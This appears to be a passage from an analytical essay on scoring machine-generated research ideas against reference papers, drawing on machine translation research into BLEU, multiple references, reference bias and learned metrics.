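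The best argument for scoring against a single reference is that recovering the published idea is worth measuring for its own sake. He-Yueya and colleagues defend the published insight as a "measurable proxy for the next conceptual leap", and Jiang argues that anticipating real research trends is meaningful even if incomplete. A funder who wants to know where a field is heading, or a student who worries that someone else will publish first, can directly use a model that predicts the next paper. For them, an idea that nobody pursued is a wrong forecast, however sound, so marking it wrong is not a false negative.

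This defence works as long as the conclusions are about forecasting, but these are easily mistaken for conclusions about quality. Jiang acknowledges that a score of zero does not make an idea bad, yet presents HindSight as a measure of idea quality. Jiang also labels 60 of the 200 ideas "overhyped" because the judge rated them highly but they scored low on HindSight, which combines matching with the citations and venue of the matched papers. One of them, a game-theoretic framework for aligning systems of several AI agents, received 8.0 from the judge but matched no paper. Jiang considers it too broad to publish, which may well be right, but the missing match doesn't show that. Some of the 60 could be valid alternatives, and finding out would require someone able to judge the ideas directly.

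### How many unmatched ideas are sound?

Nobody appears to have measured this share directly. The closest result that Zhang and colleagues report concerns the columns of comparison tables, not research ideas. For ideas, the share would follow from recovery $R$ and the share of all ideas that are sound:

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{no match}) = \frac{S-R}{1-R} .$$

The best model in the *Reconstruction* benchmark had a recovery of 13.3%. The share of its unmatched ideas that were sound depends on $S$, the share of all its ideas that were sound. If $S$ were 30%, 19% of the unmatched ideas would be sound. If $S$ were 60%, the figure would be 54%.

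A benchmark without a reference doesn't necessarily supply $S$. Wang and colleagues, who object that single-reference scores penalise valid alternatives, don't use a later paper as the answer in their own benchmark. Each proposal has to name a gap in the literature, a hypothesis, a small test, a decisive metric and the results that would support or refute the hypothesis. A judge then compares two proposals at a time. Dropping the reference removes the penalty for being different, but the comparisons only rank the models. The judge can pick a winner even if both proposals are unsound, so the number of wins doesn't measure how many ideas are worth testing.

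The easiest way to estimate $S$ would be to ask a language model whether each idea is sound. Ho and colleagues tested this on 1,099 research proposals, which they made by extracting the ideas and planned experiments, but not the results, from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They counted a proposal as sound if the paper's reviewers gave it an average soundness score of at least 3, counted it as unsound if the average was 2 or lower, and excluded those in between. Under standard instructions, twelve models accepted an average of 91.8% of the sound proposals, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. Stricter instructions, to reject unless the idea and the experiments were clearly strong, lowered these figures to 36.2% and 19.9%.

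Applying these error rates to the two invented systems shows how badly such a judge would count.

| Judge | Sound proposals accepted | Unsound proposals accepted | Accepted from A (60 sound) | Accepted from B (30 sound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, standard instructions | 91.8% | 74.0% | 85 | 79 |
| Average of 12 models, strict instructions | 36.2% | 19.9% | 30 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4, standard instructions | 74.6% | 35.4% | 59 | 47 |

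All three put A first, but the difference of 30 sound ideas shrinks to between 5 and 12. The two averages also give badly wrong counts for at least one system. GPT-5.4's count for A is almost exactly right, but only because its two kinds of error cancel out. One could use the error rates to correct the counts, but these rates come from human papers and could be quite different for machine-written ideas. Access to the literature did not solve the problem either. ScholarEval, which looks up related papers, still accepted 65.7% of the unsound proposals in the subset it covered well, at the strictest threshold Ho and colleagues report.

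Model judges are more useful for catching obvious flaws. When Ho and colleagues replaced the experiments in 100 sound proposals with ones that clearly didn't fit the hypothesis, the share GPT-5.4 accepted fell from 77% to 1%. A model could therefore remove the worst ideas before experts look at the rest.

Experts don't provide a simple standard either. Twelve machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals, one researcher per proposal, from the hypothesis and experimental plan alone. The percentages that Ho and colleagues report imply that the researchers called 86 sound. Of the 119 proposals whose papers had received high soundness scores, they accepted only 69, or 58%. The original reviewers may have been swayed by good results, or the extracted plans may have lacked details that the papers contain. Either way, an unmatched idea should not have to pass a soundness check that many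 references would fail.

Reviewers may also overrate machine-written ideas when they judge them before anyone has carried them out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out one randomly assigned idea each. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had written 24. The researchers spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper about the results. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the papers, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with earlier ratings of the ideas alone.

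| Change in score after execution (scale 1 to 10) | Human ideas | Machine ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.01 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | +0.08 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | −0.05 | −1.88 |
| Overall | −0.63 | −1.98 |

The machine ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four measures. They went from higher before execution to lower afterwards on every measure, though the final differences were not significant with only 43 ideas. Expert ratings of written ideas would therefore probably overestimate $S$ for machines. Changes to the plans explain only a small part of the drop. For instance, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one in six machine ideas, but excluding these six did not change the conclusions.

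A lower score after execution doesn't mean that an idea was unsound. Reviewers marked one project down because its method was hardly better than a basic prompt, which is disappointing but doesn't mean the idea wasn't worth trying. Si and colleagues collected soundness scores for the finished papers, which averaged 5.38 for human ideas and 4.73 for machine ideas. The difference is significant if all 181 reviews count as independent, but each project had four or five reviews, so this overstates the certainty. The scores also depend on how well the researchers ran the experiments. We can't tell from them how many ideas were sound, but a gap of 0.65 points makes it unlikely that the machine ideas were mostly nonsense while the human ones were fine.

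The ideas in this study all concerned prompting techniques, and newer models may do better or worse. Si and colleagues also didn't compare the ideas with a reference, so their data can't show whether matched ideas turn out better than unmatched ones.

### A study that would measure it

The missing study could start from an existing benchmark, using papers that became public after the models' training cutoffs. Several systems would generate ideas, and the usual similarity judge would score them. People would then check a sample of the verdicts, so that a paraphrase of the reference idea that the judge had missed would not count as a valid alternative.

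Next, experts in each subfield would rate a random sample of matched and unmatched ideas as sound or unsound and name any flaw they found. They should not know which ideas had matched, and the researchers would have to exclude ratings from anyone who recognised the published paper. The sample should also include the reference ideas, rewritten in the same format, and some ideas with a deliberate flaw, to measure how often experts reject published ideas and how often they miss a real problem.

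If experts find a share $f$ of the unmatched ideas and a share $g$ of the matched ideas sound, the share of sound ideas that are false negatives is

$$\frac{(1-R)\,f}{(1-R)\,f + R\,g} .$$

For system A, with $R = 0.12$, $f = 48/88$ and $g = 1$, this gives 80%. Computing this share for each system would also test the ranking condition, since $m$ is one minus the share. With 200 unmatched ideas per system, the margin of error for $f$ would be about 7 percentage points, not counting the experts' mistakes. Si and colleagues paid $50 per review, so at that rate three experts per idea would cost about $30,000 per system. The cost would probably be lower, because a proposal takes less time to read than a paper with code.

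Carrying out the ideas would be much more expensive. At the execution study's rates of $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, each idea would cost about $2,660 before computing costs, so twenty matched and twenty unmatched ideas would cost roughly $106,000. Random assignment would again keep researchers from choosing the ideas they liked best. Since machines would have written all forty, a general tendency to overrate machine ideas before they are carried out would affect both groups. Comparing the two groups' results would then show whether matching a published paper predicts better research, although forty projects could reveal only a large difference.

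## Single and multiple references in machine translation

Machine translation researchers have often compared single-reference scores with human judgments of quality, a comparison still missing for research ideas. The comparison is easier in translation, partly because a person can rate a translated sentence in less than a minute. The scores have the same weakness in both fields. In translation, a formula compares a system's translation of a sentence with a professional translator's version (the *reference translation*), so a correct translation in different words loses points.

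### How BLEU counts matches

The best-known formula is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos, Ward and Zhu introduced in 2002. It counts *n-grams*, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words, and treats punctuation marks as words. For each length from one to four, it computes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

$$p_n = \frac{\text{matching n-grams in the output}}{\text{all n-grams in the output}}$$

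Without a further rule, an output that repeats "the" ten times would have a perfect $p_1$ whenever the reference contains that word. BLEU therefore *clips* the count, so that an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The four precisions then go into a geometric mean:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

The *brevity penalty* $BP$ keeps systems from scoring well by outputting just a few safe words. It is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise, where $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference. An output half as long as the reference keeps 37% of its score.

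BLEU was also designed to work with several references, because translators can legitimately choose different words. An n-gram matches if it occurs in any of the references, up to the largest number of times it occurs in a single one. $r$ is the length of the reference closest in length to the output. But references take a lot of money and work to produce, so most test sets have only one.

*A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (Bawden, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of what can go wrong with a single reference. The reference is "This did not bother anybody." and the output is "Nobody was bothered by this." The table adds a made-up second reference, "Nobody was troubled by this.", and two wrong translations. It treats capital and lowercase letters as the same.

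| Output | Correct? | Words matched, one reference | Pairs matched, one reference | Words matched, both references | Pairs matched, both references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody was bothered by this. | Yes | 2/6 | 0/5 | 5/6 | 3/5 |
| This did not bother everybody. | No | 5/6 | 3/5 | 5/6 | 3/5 |
| Nobody did not bother anybody. | No | 5/6 | 4/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |

With one reference, the correct translation shares only "this" and the full stop with it, and both wrong translations do far better. Adding the second reference moves the correct translation from last place to a tie with "This did not bother everybody." If BLEU counted matches only up to word pairs, the correct translation's score would rise from 0 to 0.71. But the second reference also helps the nonsensical sentence at the bottom, because "nobody" now counts as a match.

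Even with both references, no four-word run in the correct translation matches, so its full BLEU score would still be zero. For this reason, researchers usually add up the counts over a whole test set before dividing. When they need a score for a single sentence, they smooth the zero counts.

### How many translations a few references leave out

Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, tried to write down all correct translations of a sentence. They took 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words, and had annotators list interchangeable English phrases for each part, then for larger and larger parts. In their Spanish example, the list for "primer ministro" includes "prime minister", "premier" and "head of government". The lists form a network, and each path through it is one translation. A single annotator's network had a median of 1.5 million paths for Arabic sentences and 5.2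 million for Chinese ones. Merging all annotators' networks and letting paths switch between them raised the medians to 210 billion and 850 billion.

These figures are less dramatic than they look, because independent choices multiply. A sentence with ten places where the translator has ten options gives ten billion translations, most of which differ only in a few synonyms. Some paths are also bad English. Dreyer and Marcu had three readers check the 1,836 paths that came closest to real translations, and 90% were grammatical according to at least one reader, which is a lenient test.

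Even with billions of paths, the networks did not contain every translation that professionals had produced independently. Turning such a translation into the nearest path took edits amounting to 19% of its length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the edits were trivial, such as an optional "the" or "this" in place of "that", but the rest were harder to predict. A handful of additional references therefore won't contain the next translator's version either, although that version can share more n-grams with them than with a single reference.

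Dreyer and Marcu also scored the professional translations, which shows how BLEU scores texts that are almost certainly good. The figures below are for Arabic, converted so that 100 is a perfect score. HyTER, their own metric, counts the edits needed to reach the nearest path in the network.

| Score | Professional translations | Machine translations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference | 40.1 | 30.9 | 9.2 |
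| BLEU, three references | 58.5 | 42.6 | 15.9 |
| HyTER | 81.6 | 65.1 | 16.5 |
| Human raters | 94.7 | 49.6 | 45.1 |

The scales differ, so only large differences between the rows mean much. Still, human raters found the professional translations nearly perfect, while their BLEU scores with one reference were only slightly above those of 2010-era machine output. Going from one reference to three raised BLEU scores more for the professional translations than for the machine output.

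More references also made BLEU agree better with people on short texts. Agreement was measured against HTER, which counts the corrections an experienced annotator makes to the output. For single Chinese sentences, BLEU's correlation with HTER was 0.46 with one reference and 0.61 with four. For documents of 64 sentences it was 0.98 and 0.97, so the additional references no longer mattered. Dreyer and Marcu drew all these documents from the same 82 sentences, so the long ones overlap heavily and mostly repeat one comparison of five systems. But the pattern makes sense, because a translation that happens to use a different synonym from the reference in one sentence will happen to use the same one in another, and these chance differences average out over many sentences.

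A test set may be able to make up for having few references by having many sentences. *Scratching the Surface of Possible Translations* (Bojar, Macháček and colleagues, 2013) studied this trade-off. Its method produces very large reference sets, and the accompanying dataset, *Many Czech References for 50 Sentences Selected from WMT11 Data* (2013), contains 15.4 million Czech translations of 50 English sentences. According to *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation* (2024), the study found that 3,000 sentences with one reference each can be about as useful as a smaller test set with six or seven references per sentence. This result concerns BLEU and phrase-based systems, an older type of statistical system that assembles translations from short phrases.

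### Systems that lose more than others

As with research ideas, a larger test set doesn't help when one system's good answers match the reference less often than another's. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) reported two cases of this in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*.

In the 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation by NIST, the American standards institute, human judges ranked one of the seven entries first, but it came sixth by BLEU, even though the evaluation used four references per sentence. In one example, about an Iranian minister's absence from a conference and Iran's role in Iraq, this entry had "will not attend" and "interfering" where one of the references had "would boycott" and "meddling". The judges gave its translation 4s and 5s out of 5 for both meaning and fluency. A competing translation with a similar number of matching n-grams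 omitted the minister's absence and got 2s and 3s.

English speakers had produced the winning entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six entries were fully automatic phrase-based systems, all trained on the same parallel texts, and most of their developers had tuned them to maximise BLEU. BLEU explained 87% of the variation in the judges' ratings of meaning among these six, but 14% when the winning entry was included.

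For the other case, Callison-Burch and colleagues set up their own comparison between Systran, which translated by hand-written rules, and a statistical system trained on so little data that its BLEU score was only slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated translations of 300 French sentences, and their ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated the quality of Systran's translations.

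Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore recommend BLEU for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems of the same type, but advise against using it to compare systems that work in radically different ways. They also suggest that some methods may be worth revisiting if earlier researchers dismissed them because they did not improve BLEU scores.

### When people judge against a reference

*Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2016) tested whether human judges recognise a correct translation whatever reference they see. The study used 100 machine translations of Chinese sentences. Each sentence also had four professional translations, all written under the same guidelines, to serve as references. Twenty native English speakers rated, from 1 to 5, how much of the reference's meaning each machine translation conveyed. They were split into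 four groups of five, and each group saw a different reference. Five more annotators, who knew both languages, compared the machine translations with the Chinese originals.

The same 100 outputs received average ratings of 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74, depending on which reference the annotators saw. One machine translation read "But all this is beyond the control of you." Annotators who saw the reference "But all this is beyond your control." gave it an average of 3.4, while those who saw "However, you cannot choose yourself." gave it 2.0. Shared words do not fully explain the effect, since the reference that led to the highest human ratings produced the lowest BLEU score.

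Average ratings could also differ because some groups happened to contain stricter annotators. Fomicheva and Specia therefore compared the agreement between pairs of annotators, using a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.373 for pairs who had seen the same reference and 0.330 for pairs who had seen different ones. This difference is statistically significant but much less striking than the differences in average ratings. Annotators who worked from the Chinese original agreed at 0.336, only slightly more than those with different references.

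The experiment probably exaggerates the bias in ordinary test sets, because Fomicheva and Specia chose the 100 sentences, out of 919, for which an automatic similarity score varied most between the references. A 2017 reinvestigation by Ma and colleagues also disputed the finding. If the bias is real, checking a metric against people who have seen the same reference has the same drawback as the student ratings in GIANTS. Fomicheva and Specia recommend that annotators compare a translation with the original text instead.

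### Why extra references often change little

The results so far suggest collecting more references. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, found that whether this helps depends on the kind of reference. They used the 22 systems in the 2019 English-to-German competition at WMT, an annual machine translation conference. The test set of 1,997 sentences came with one reference translation per sentence. They ordered a second from professional translators, then asked linguists to paraphrase both, changing as much as possible while keeping the meaning.

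For the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle", the standard reference keeps the English order, with the bells falling silent because churches in Harlem have problems. One German paraphrase puts the problems first, saying that the problems in Harlem's churches silence the bells of St. Martin.

Freitag and colleagues then compared BLEU's ranking of the systems with the human ranking. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite order.

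| References used for BLEU | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Original reference | 0.72 |
| Additional translation | 0.76 |
| Both translations | 0.75 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the additional translation | 0.77 |
| Both paraphrases | 0.79 |
| All four | 0.75 |

The 22 systems form 231 pairs. Ignoring ties, BLEU puts about 32 of them in the wrong order with the original reference, about 29 with both translations, and about 24 with only the paraphrase of the original. These differences could be partly luck, but on the 2018 test set a paraphrased reference raised tau even more, from 0.75 to 0.91.

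The improvement matters most among the best systems, where BLEU is least reliable. Of the seven best systems of 2019, Facebook's ranked first in the human ratings but sixth by BLEU with the original reference. With the paraphrased reference, BLEU ranked Facebook's system first and matched the human order of all seven, apart from ties.

Human raters scored the paraphrases slightly lower for accuracy than the translations they came from (for the original reference, 81.8 out of 100 after paraphrasing and 85.3 before), so greater accuracy does not explain why the paraphrases did better. Freitag and colleagues also built a set from the best-rated of all four versions of each sentence. That set was rated 95.3, but its tau was 0.79, no better than that of the paraphrased original.

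Their explanation is *translationese*, translators' tendency to keep the word order and phrasing of the source language. Two professional translations usually share this habit, so adding a second covers more wordings in that style but still penalises a system that writes more natural German. The n-gram counts are consistent with this. With a standard reference, the four-word run that Facebook's system matched most often was the German for ", he said.", with 28 matches. With a paraphrased reference, the most frequent matches had more content, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

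The same counts explain why all four references together did no better than the two translations. Most n-grams that match a paraphrase also match one of the standard references, so including the paraphrases adds few new matches. The common phrases from the standard references still dominate the score, whereas using the paraphrase alone removes them.

Freitag and colleagues also tested this explanation on three systems of their own. One learned only from pairs of original and translated sentences. Another also learned from *back-translation*, for which a machine translates ordinary German texts into English to create additional training pairs. In the third, a separate model rewrote the translations to sound more natural. Humans preferred both systems with additional German data, but BLEU ranked the plain system first:

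| Rating | Plain | With rewriting | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters (0 to 100) | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, original reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrase of the original | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

The paraphrase gives the right order, but the margins are so small that this row alone is weak evidence. The large error in the row above is more convincing. A developer who relied on BLEU with the original reference would have rejected two methods that improved the translations.

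### How extra references reward wrong translations

Generating paraphrases automatically takes little work. Bawden and colleagues added up to twenty such paraphrases to each reference in the WMT 2019 test sets for translation into English and checked whether this made BLEU agree better with human ratings. With five paraphrases, the correlation across systems rose by 0.02 on average. Even the most diverse set of paraphrases raised it by only 0.024, with changes for individual languages between −0.002 and +0.067. Using ten or twenty paraphrases instead of five brought no further improvement. In every case, BLEU remained far behind the best metrics in that year's comparison.

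Poor paraphrases are not the main reason. Two native English speakers wrote five paraphrases of each reference for 500 German sentences, making them as different from each other as they could. Bawden and colleagues then checked, for pairs of translations of the same sentence, whether BLEU gave the higher score to the one humans had rated higher. Adding the human paraphrases corrected BLEU's ranking in 8.30% of these comparisons and made a correct ranking wrong in 6.46%.

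Comparisons go wrong in this way because BLEU pools the n-grams from all references without checking whether they fit together. Callison-Burch and colleagues had worked out how much nonsense this permits. In one of their examples, an 18-word output shares ten word pairs with its four references. Cutting the sentence wherever a pair doesn't match gives eight pieces, which can be rearranged in $8! = 40{,}320$ ways without losing a match. One version begins "which will he was , when taken". An output can also combine words from different references, such as both "carry" and "take" for the same verb. Each added reference makes more such matches possible, as the word "nobody" did in the invented example.

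More diverse paraphrases generally helped more, but diversity alone was not enough. Bawden and colleagues also searched for phrases that at least three quarters of the better systems used but the reference lacked, and generated paraphrases containing them. These paraphrases were much less diverse, yet on average they improved BLEU's agreement with human ratings across systems slightly more than any of the diverse sets did. The method is hardly practical, because it requires knowing in advance which systems are good. But the result suggests that a few references close to the translations systems actually produce help more than many references far from them.

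### Learned metrics and scores without a reference

Newer metrics depend less on exact wording. Some compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent the meaning of words in context, so that "meddling" and "interfering" count as similar. YiSi-1, the best metric for English-to-German at WMT 2019, works this way. In the experiment with 22 systems, it reached a tau of 0.78 with the original reference, compared with 0.72 for BLEU. But BLEU reached 0.79 with a paraphrased reference, so changing the reference helped as much as changing the metric. Combining the two changes helped further, and YiSi-1 reached 0.86 when Freitag and colleagues gave it the better-rated of the two paraphrases for each sentence.

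*Learned metrics* are neural networks trained on translations that people have already rated, so that they can predict the rating of a new one. The reference is only one of the inputs, and the network can learn from the ratings which differences matter. In 2022 the researchers who ran WMT's comparison of metrics recommended neural metrics over BLEU and similar scores, which correlate poorly with human ratings. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation* notes that bad references still lower the agreement between metrics and human ratings. Many metrics can take several references, often by averaging the scores, but an average penalises a translation for being unlike the other references even when it matches one of them perfectly.

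*Quality estimation* uses no reference. A network predicts how good a translation is from the source sentence and the translation alone, which is the automatic counterpart of what Fomicheva and Specia recommend for human judges. A correct translation is then not penalized for differing from a particular translator's version. Some reference bias could remain if the network was trained on the judgments of annotators who had compared translations with a reference, since it would also learn their preference for translations that resemble the reference.

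In 2024, most of the commonly used metrics still needed a reference. Quality estimation, which scores a translation without one, is possible because the source sentence determines what a correct translation must mean, whereas a research question leaves open what a good idea should contain.

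## Whether more references solve the problem for research ideas

If one reference idea is too few, the natural remedy is to use several. Translation researchers have tried this with mixed results. Extra references brought BLEU closer to human judgments of short texts, but they also raised the scores of some wrong translations. The case for doing the same with research ideas rests on an analogy, which one can write out as an argument:

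1. The reference is one member of a large set of good answers, so a good answer that differs from it loses points unfairly.
2. Good answers to the same prompt have so much in common that most of them will resemble at least one of a few references.
3. People can produce the extra references when they need them.
4. A few more references will therefore remove most of the unfair losses.

### Where the analogy with translation fails

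A reference for a research idea is also one sample from a large set. He-Yueya and colleagues found pairs of parent papers where each pair had led to several published insights, so at least for those pairs, the reference is almost certainly not the only valid idea.

Two sound research ideas may share nothing except the question they answer, whereas all correct translations of a sentence share its meaning. A paraphrase of a correct translation is therefore usually another correct translation, which BLEU might have missed. A paraphrase of a reference idea is still the same idea, and a competent similarity judge would have accepted it anyway. Adding paraphrases as references can correct some of the judge's mistakes, but it adds no alternative ideas.

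In the invented example about long passages, the random-position idea would still score zero if we added ten rewordings of the reordering idea as references. To score higher, it needs its own reference, such as a second paper that trains models on randomly placed answers. In a third approach, the *separate-reading idea*, the model reads each passage separately and a final step combines the answers, so that no passage sits in the middle. This idea is sound, though it takes more computation, but the second paper would not raise its score because it has little in common with the other two ideas.

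The share of sound ideas that match a reference, $m$, shows how much each new reference helps. Group a system's sound ideas so that paraphrases count as one idea, and let $p_j$ be the share that proposes idea $j$. With a perfect judge and a set $R$ of distinct reference ideas,

$$m = \sum_{j \in R} p_j .$$

Adding a reference to $R$ increases coverage only if its idea is new, not a paraphrase of one already there. If sound proposals are spread evenly over fifty distinct ideas, one reference covers 2% of them and ten references with different ideas cover 20%, which leaves 80% as false negatives. If half of the sound proposals share the same idea, a single well-chosen reference covers 50%. Nobody appears to have measured which case is closer to the truth.

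Whether extra references correct a comparison between two systems depends on how far they even out the match rates. In the earlier example, system A had twice as many sound ideas per 100 as system B (60 against 30) but lost by 12 matches to 18. Suppose extra references raise the match rates to 90% for B and 50% for A. A then correctly leads by 30 matches to 27. But if A's rate rises only to 30%, B leads by 27 to 18, a larger margin than before. The second outcome could easily happen if B's ideas tend towards heavily published directions, because the extra references come from the same literature as the first one.

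Producing the references is also harder. Dreyer and Marcu's annotators reached billions of translations by combining interchangeable phrases, but a research question doesn't divide into parts the way a sentence does. A researcher listing alternatives to the reordering idea has to invent them, which is what the models have to do in the benchmark, and the list will still leave out sound ideas that nobody has had yet.

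Benchmark builders rely on published papers for references, so an unpublished idea has none. Some ideas remain unpublished because they failed when someone tried them, so the lack of a reference is weak evidence against an idea. Others remain unpublished because nobody thought of them, nobody had the money, or reviewers rejected the paper. In translation, an agency will produce a reference for any sentence for a fee. The closest equivalent for research ideas would be to pay several experts to answer the same prompt independently. Their ideas would not depend on what got published, but each expert would add only one or two, at a far higher price than a translated sentence.

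### The Future Alignment Score

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, go much further than adding a second reference. Their *Future Alignment Score* searches a collection of later papers for the one that best matches a proposal. Each test case starts from a target paper that appeared in 2025 at one of three large machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). From it they derive a research question that leaves out the paper's key ideas, and they select up to five earlier works that it cites. A model reads the question and these works, then writes a proposal with a hypothesis, a method, claims of novelty and an experimental plan. The proposal does not have to match the target. The scoring has three steps:

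1. A search based on embeddings picks the ten later papers closest to the proposal.
2. GPT-4.1-mini rates how similar the proposal is to each of the ten. On its scale, 0 means unrelated, 3 the same broad area with a different focus, 5 some overlapping ideas, 7 a very similar direction and 10 nearly identical.
3. The highest of the ten ratings becomes the score.

In symbols,

$$\text{FAS}(P) = \max_{p \,\in\, R_{10}(P)} s(P, p) ,$$

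where $R_{10}(P)$ is the set of the ten nearest later papers and $s$ is the judge's rating. The score in GIANTS has the same form with only one paper in the set.

Wang and colleagues take the maximum because a strong proposal only needs to anticipate one later direction. They argue that an average would favour generic proposals that resemble everything on a topic a little. Two invented proposals for the question about long passages illustrate this. The specific one is the random-position idea, which is nearly the same as what one of the later papers does. The generic one suggests "a unified framework for organising long inputs".

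| Proposal | Rating against the target | Ratings against nine other papers | Single reference | Mean of ten | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 3 | 8, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 3 | 3.6 | 8 |
| Generic | 5 | 5 each time | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Only taking the maximum rating ranks the specific proposal first. Taking the mean uses the same number of references but results in the same mistake as using a single reference, so how the ratings are combined matters as much as the number of references.

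The random-position idea beats the generic proposal only because the references include the paper with the rating of 8. If that paper had never been written and the next paper in line, with a rating of 2, took its place, the maximum would drop to 4. The generic proposal would then win with its 5, even though the random-position idea would be as good as before.

Taking the maximum score across papers also gives the judge more chances to err in a proposal's favour. If it wrongly finds a strong match in 2% of comparisons, and its errors are independent, then about 18% of proposals compared against ten papers will receive at least one false match ($1 - 0.98^{10}$). Adding papers also increases the number of published ideas a flawed proposal can resemble, much as extra reference translations gave BLEU more fragments to match in a nonsensical sentence.

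Wang and colleagues tested the effect of using fewer papers by rescoring 300 cases with only the five nearest instead of ten. The averages for three systems fell by at most 0.02 points out of 10, presumably because the best match was usually among the first five. Changing the embedding model had a larger effect on individual cases, and the new scores had a correlation of about 0.71 with the old ones. Some of this difference could come from the search finding other papers, which would mean that an idea's score depends partly on whether the embedding model finds the paper most similar to it.

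The judge's overall rating takes into account the research question, which the model receives from the target paper, so a proposal can earn part of its score by repeating the question. With Qwen2.5-14B, proposals written from the question alone averaged 62.6 (Wang and colleagues multiply the ratings by ten in their main results). Adding the five earlier works raised the average to 63.0, while the works without the question gave 51.3. An average of 63 lies between "some overlapping ideas" and "a very similar direction".

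One could also use the data to measure how much the wider search helps. Every test case has a target, so one could compare a proposal's rating against the target with its highest rating against any of the papers. Proposals with a low rating against the target but a high maximum would be the alternatives that are missed with a single reference and recovered with a larger collection. Experts could then read a sample of the proposals that score low on both.

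### When a low score isn't a verdict on quality

Wang and colleagues also tested two systems built for open-ended idea generation. AI-Researcher, from the 2024 comparison by Si and colleagues, writes seed ideas and expands them into proposals. Chain-of-Ideas traces how a line of papers developed and predicts where it might go next. With every model tested, both systems scored below plain prompting, which gives the same model only the question and the earlier works.

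| Model | Plain prompting | Chain-of-Ideas | AI-Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1 | 59.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 59.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.0 | 60.8 | 55.3 |

Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that the two systems make ideas worse, because the systems were not made for forecasting, and write that the lower scores are not "a universal judgment of proposal quality". They also changed both systems from their developers' designs to give every system the same material, removing AI-Researcher's literature search and having Chain-of-Ideas treat the five supplied works as its chain.

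Their own results also support the warning. In a separate test, GPT-4.1-mini rated proposals from 1 to 5 without comparing them to any later paper. The ratings were based on whether the datasets and tools exist, whether the method addresses the question, and whether the experiments test the claims. Chain-of-Ideas averaged 3.28, AI-Researcher 3.16 and plain prompting 3.15. The differences are small and come from one judge, so they don't show that the two systems are better than plain prompting. But plain prompting no longer has the clear lead it had when proposals were scored on similarity to later papers.

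The reported order of plain prompting and Chain-of-Ideas is also inconsistent. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, plain prompting averages 6.57 and Chain-of-Ideas 6.25 in one set of results, but Wang and colleagues' description of another check with the same judge gives the opposite order. The results on all 819 test cases taken together favour plain prompting, so the description may contain a mistake.

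Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score "rewards mainstream or incremental research directions", since these dominate the conferences that supply the later papers. A strong and original proposal can score badly because nobody went on to publish anything like it. They consider the score unsuitable for ideas that draw on unusual connections between fields or that only make sense once a field has changed direction. One year of papers may be enough in machine learning, but they note that important ideas in biology or mathematics can take five years or more to spread.

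A larger collection of papers therefore reduces false negatives among ideas that someone soon published. It doesn't raise the scores of other valid ideas, which then look worse by comparison.

### HindSight and the advantage of crowded topics

HindSight, Jiang's benchmark of 200 ideas, also keeps the best of several matches, but then asks how successful the matched paper was. Each later paper $p$ has an impact of

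$$h(p) = 0.6\,\hat{c}(p) + 0.4\,v(p) ,$$

where $\hat{c}$ is its citation count, rescaled so that the least cited paper in the collection has 0 and the most cited has 1, and $v$ is 1 if it appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. The search returns the twenty nearest papers, and those above the similarity threshold count as matches. The idea's score is the highest impact among them, or zero if there are none.

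One idea, an adapter for controlling image generators with inputs other than text, matched IP-Adapter, a paper with 1,397 citations. Such matches are unusual because a few papers collect most of the citations, which leaves the rescaled count close to zero for nearly all the others. The median score for the system with literature retrieval was 0.403, barely more than the 0.4 that acceptance at a leading conference contributes by itself. For a typical idea, the score mostly depends on whether at least one similar paper got into a leading conference.

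This makes the number of papers on a topic important. Suppose each later paper on a topic has a 1% chance of matching a given idea, independently of the others. With $N$ papers, the chance of at least one match is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^N .$$

That is about 10% for a topic with 10 later papers and 63% for a topic with 100. The idea on the crowded topic has more chances to match but is no sounder. Looking only at the ten or twenty nearest papers doesn't remove this advantage, because the nearest of 3,000 papers will usually be closer than the nearest of 30. HindSight adds to the advantage, because a crowded topic also has more papers that are highly cited or appear at a leading conference.

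Jiang deliberately chose ten busy topics, among them diffusion models and language-model agents, and required at least 100 later papers for each. The collection averages about 2,760 papers per topic. This choice makes sense for a first test, because a sparse topic would produce mostly zeros, but we can learn little from the results about ideas in less active fields.

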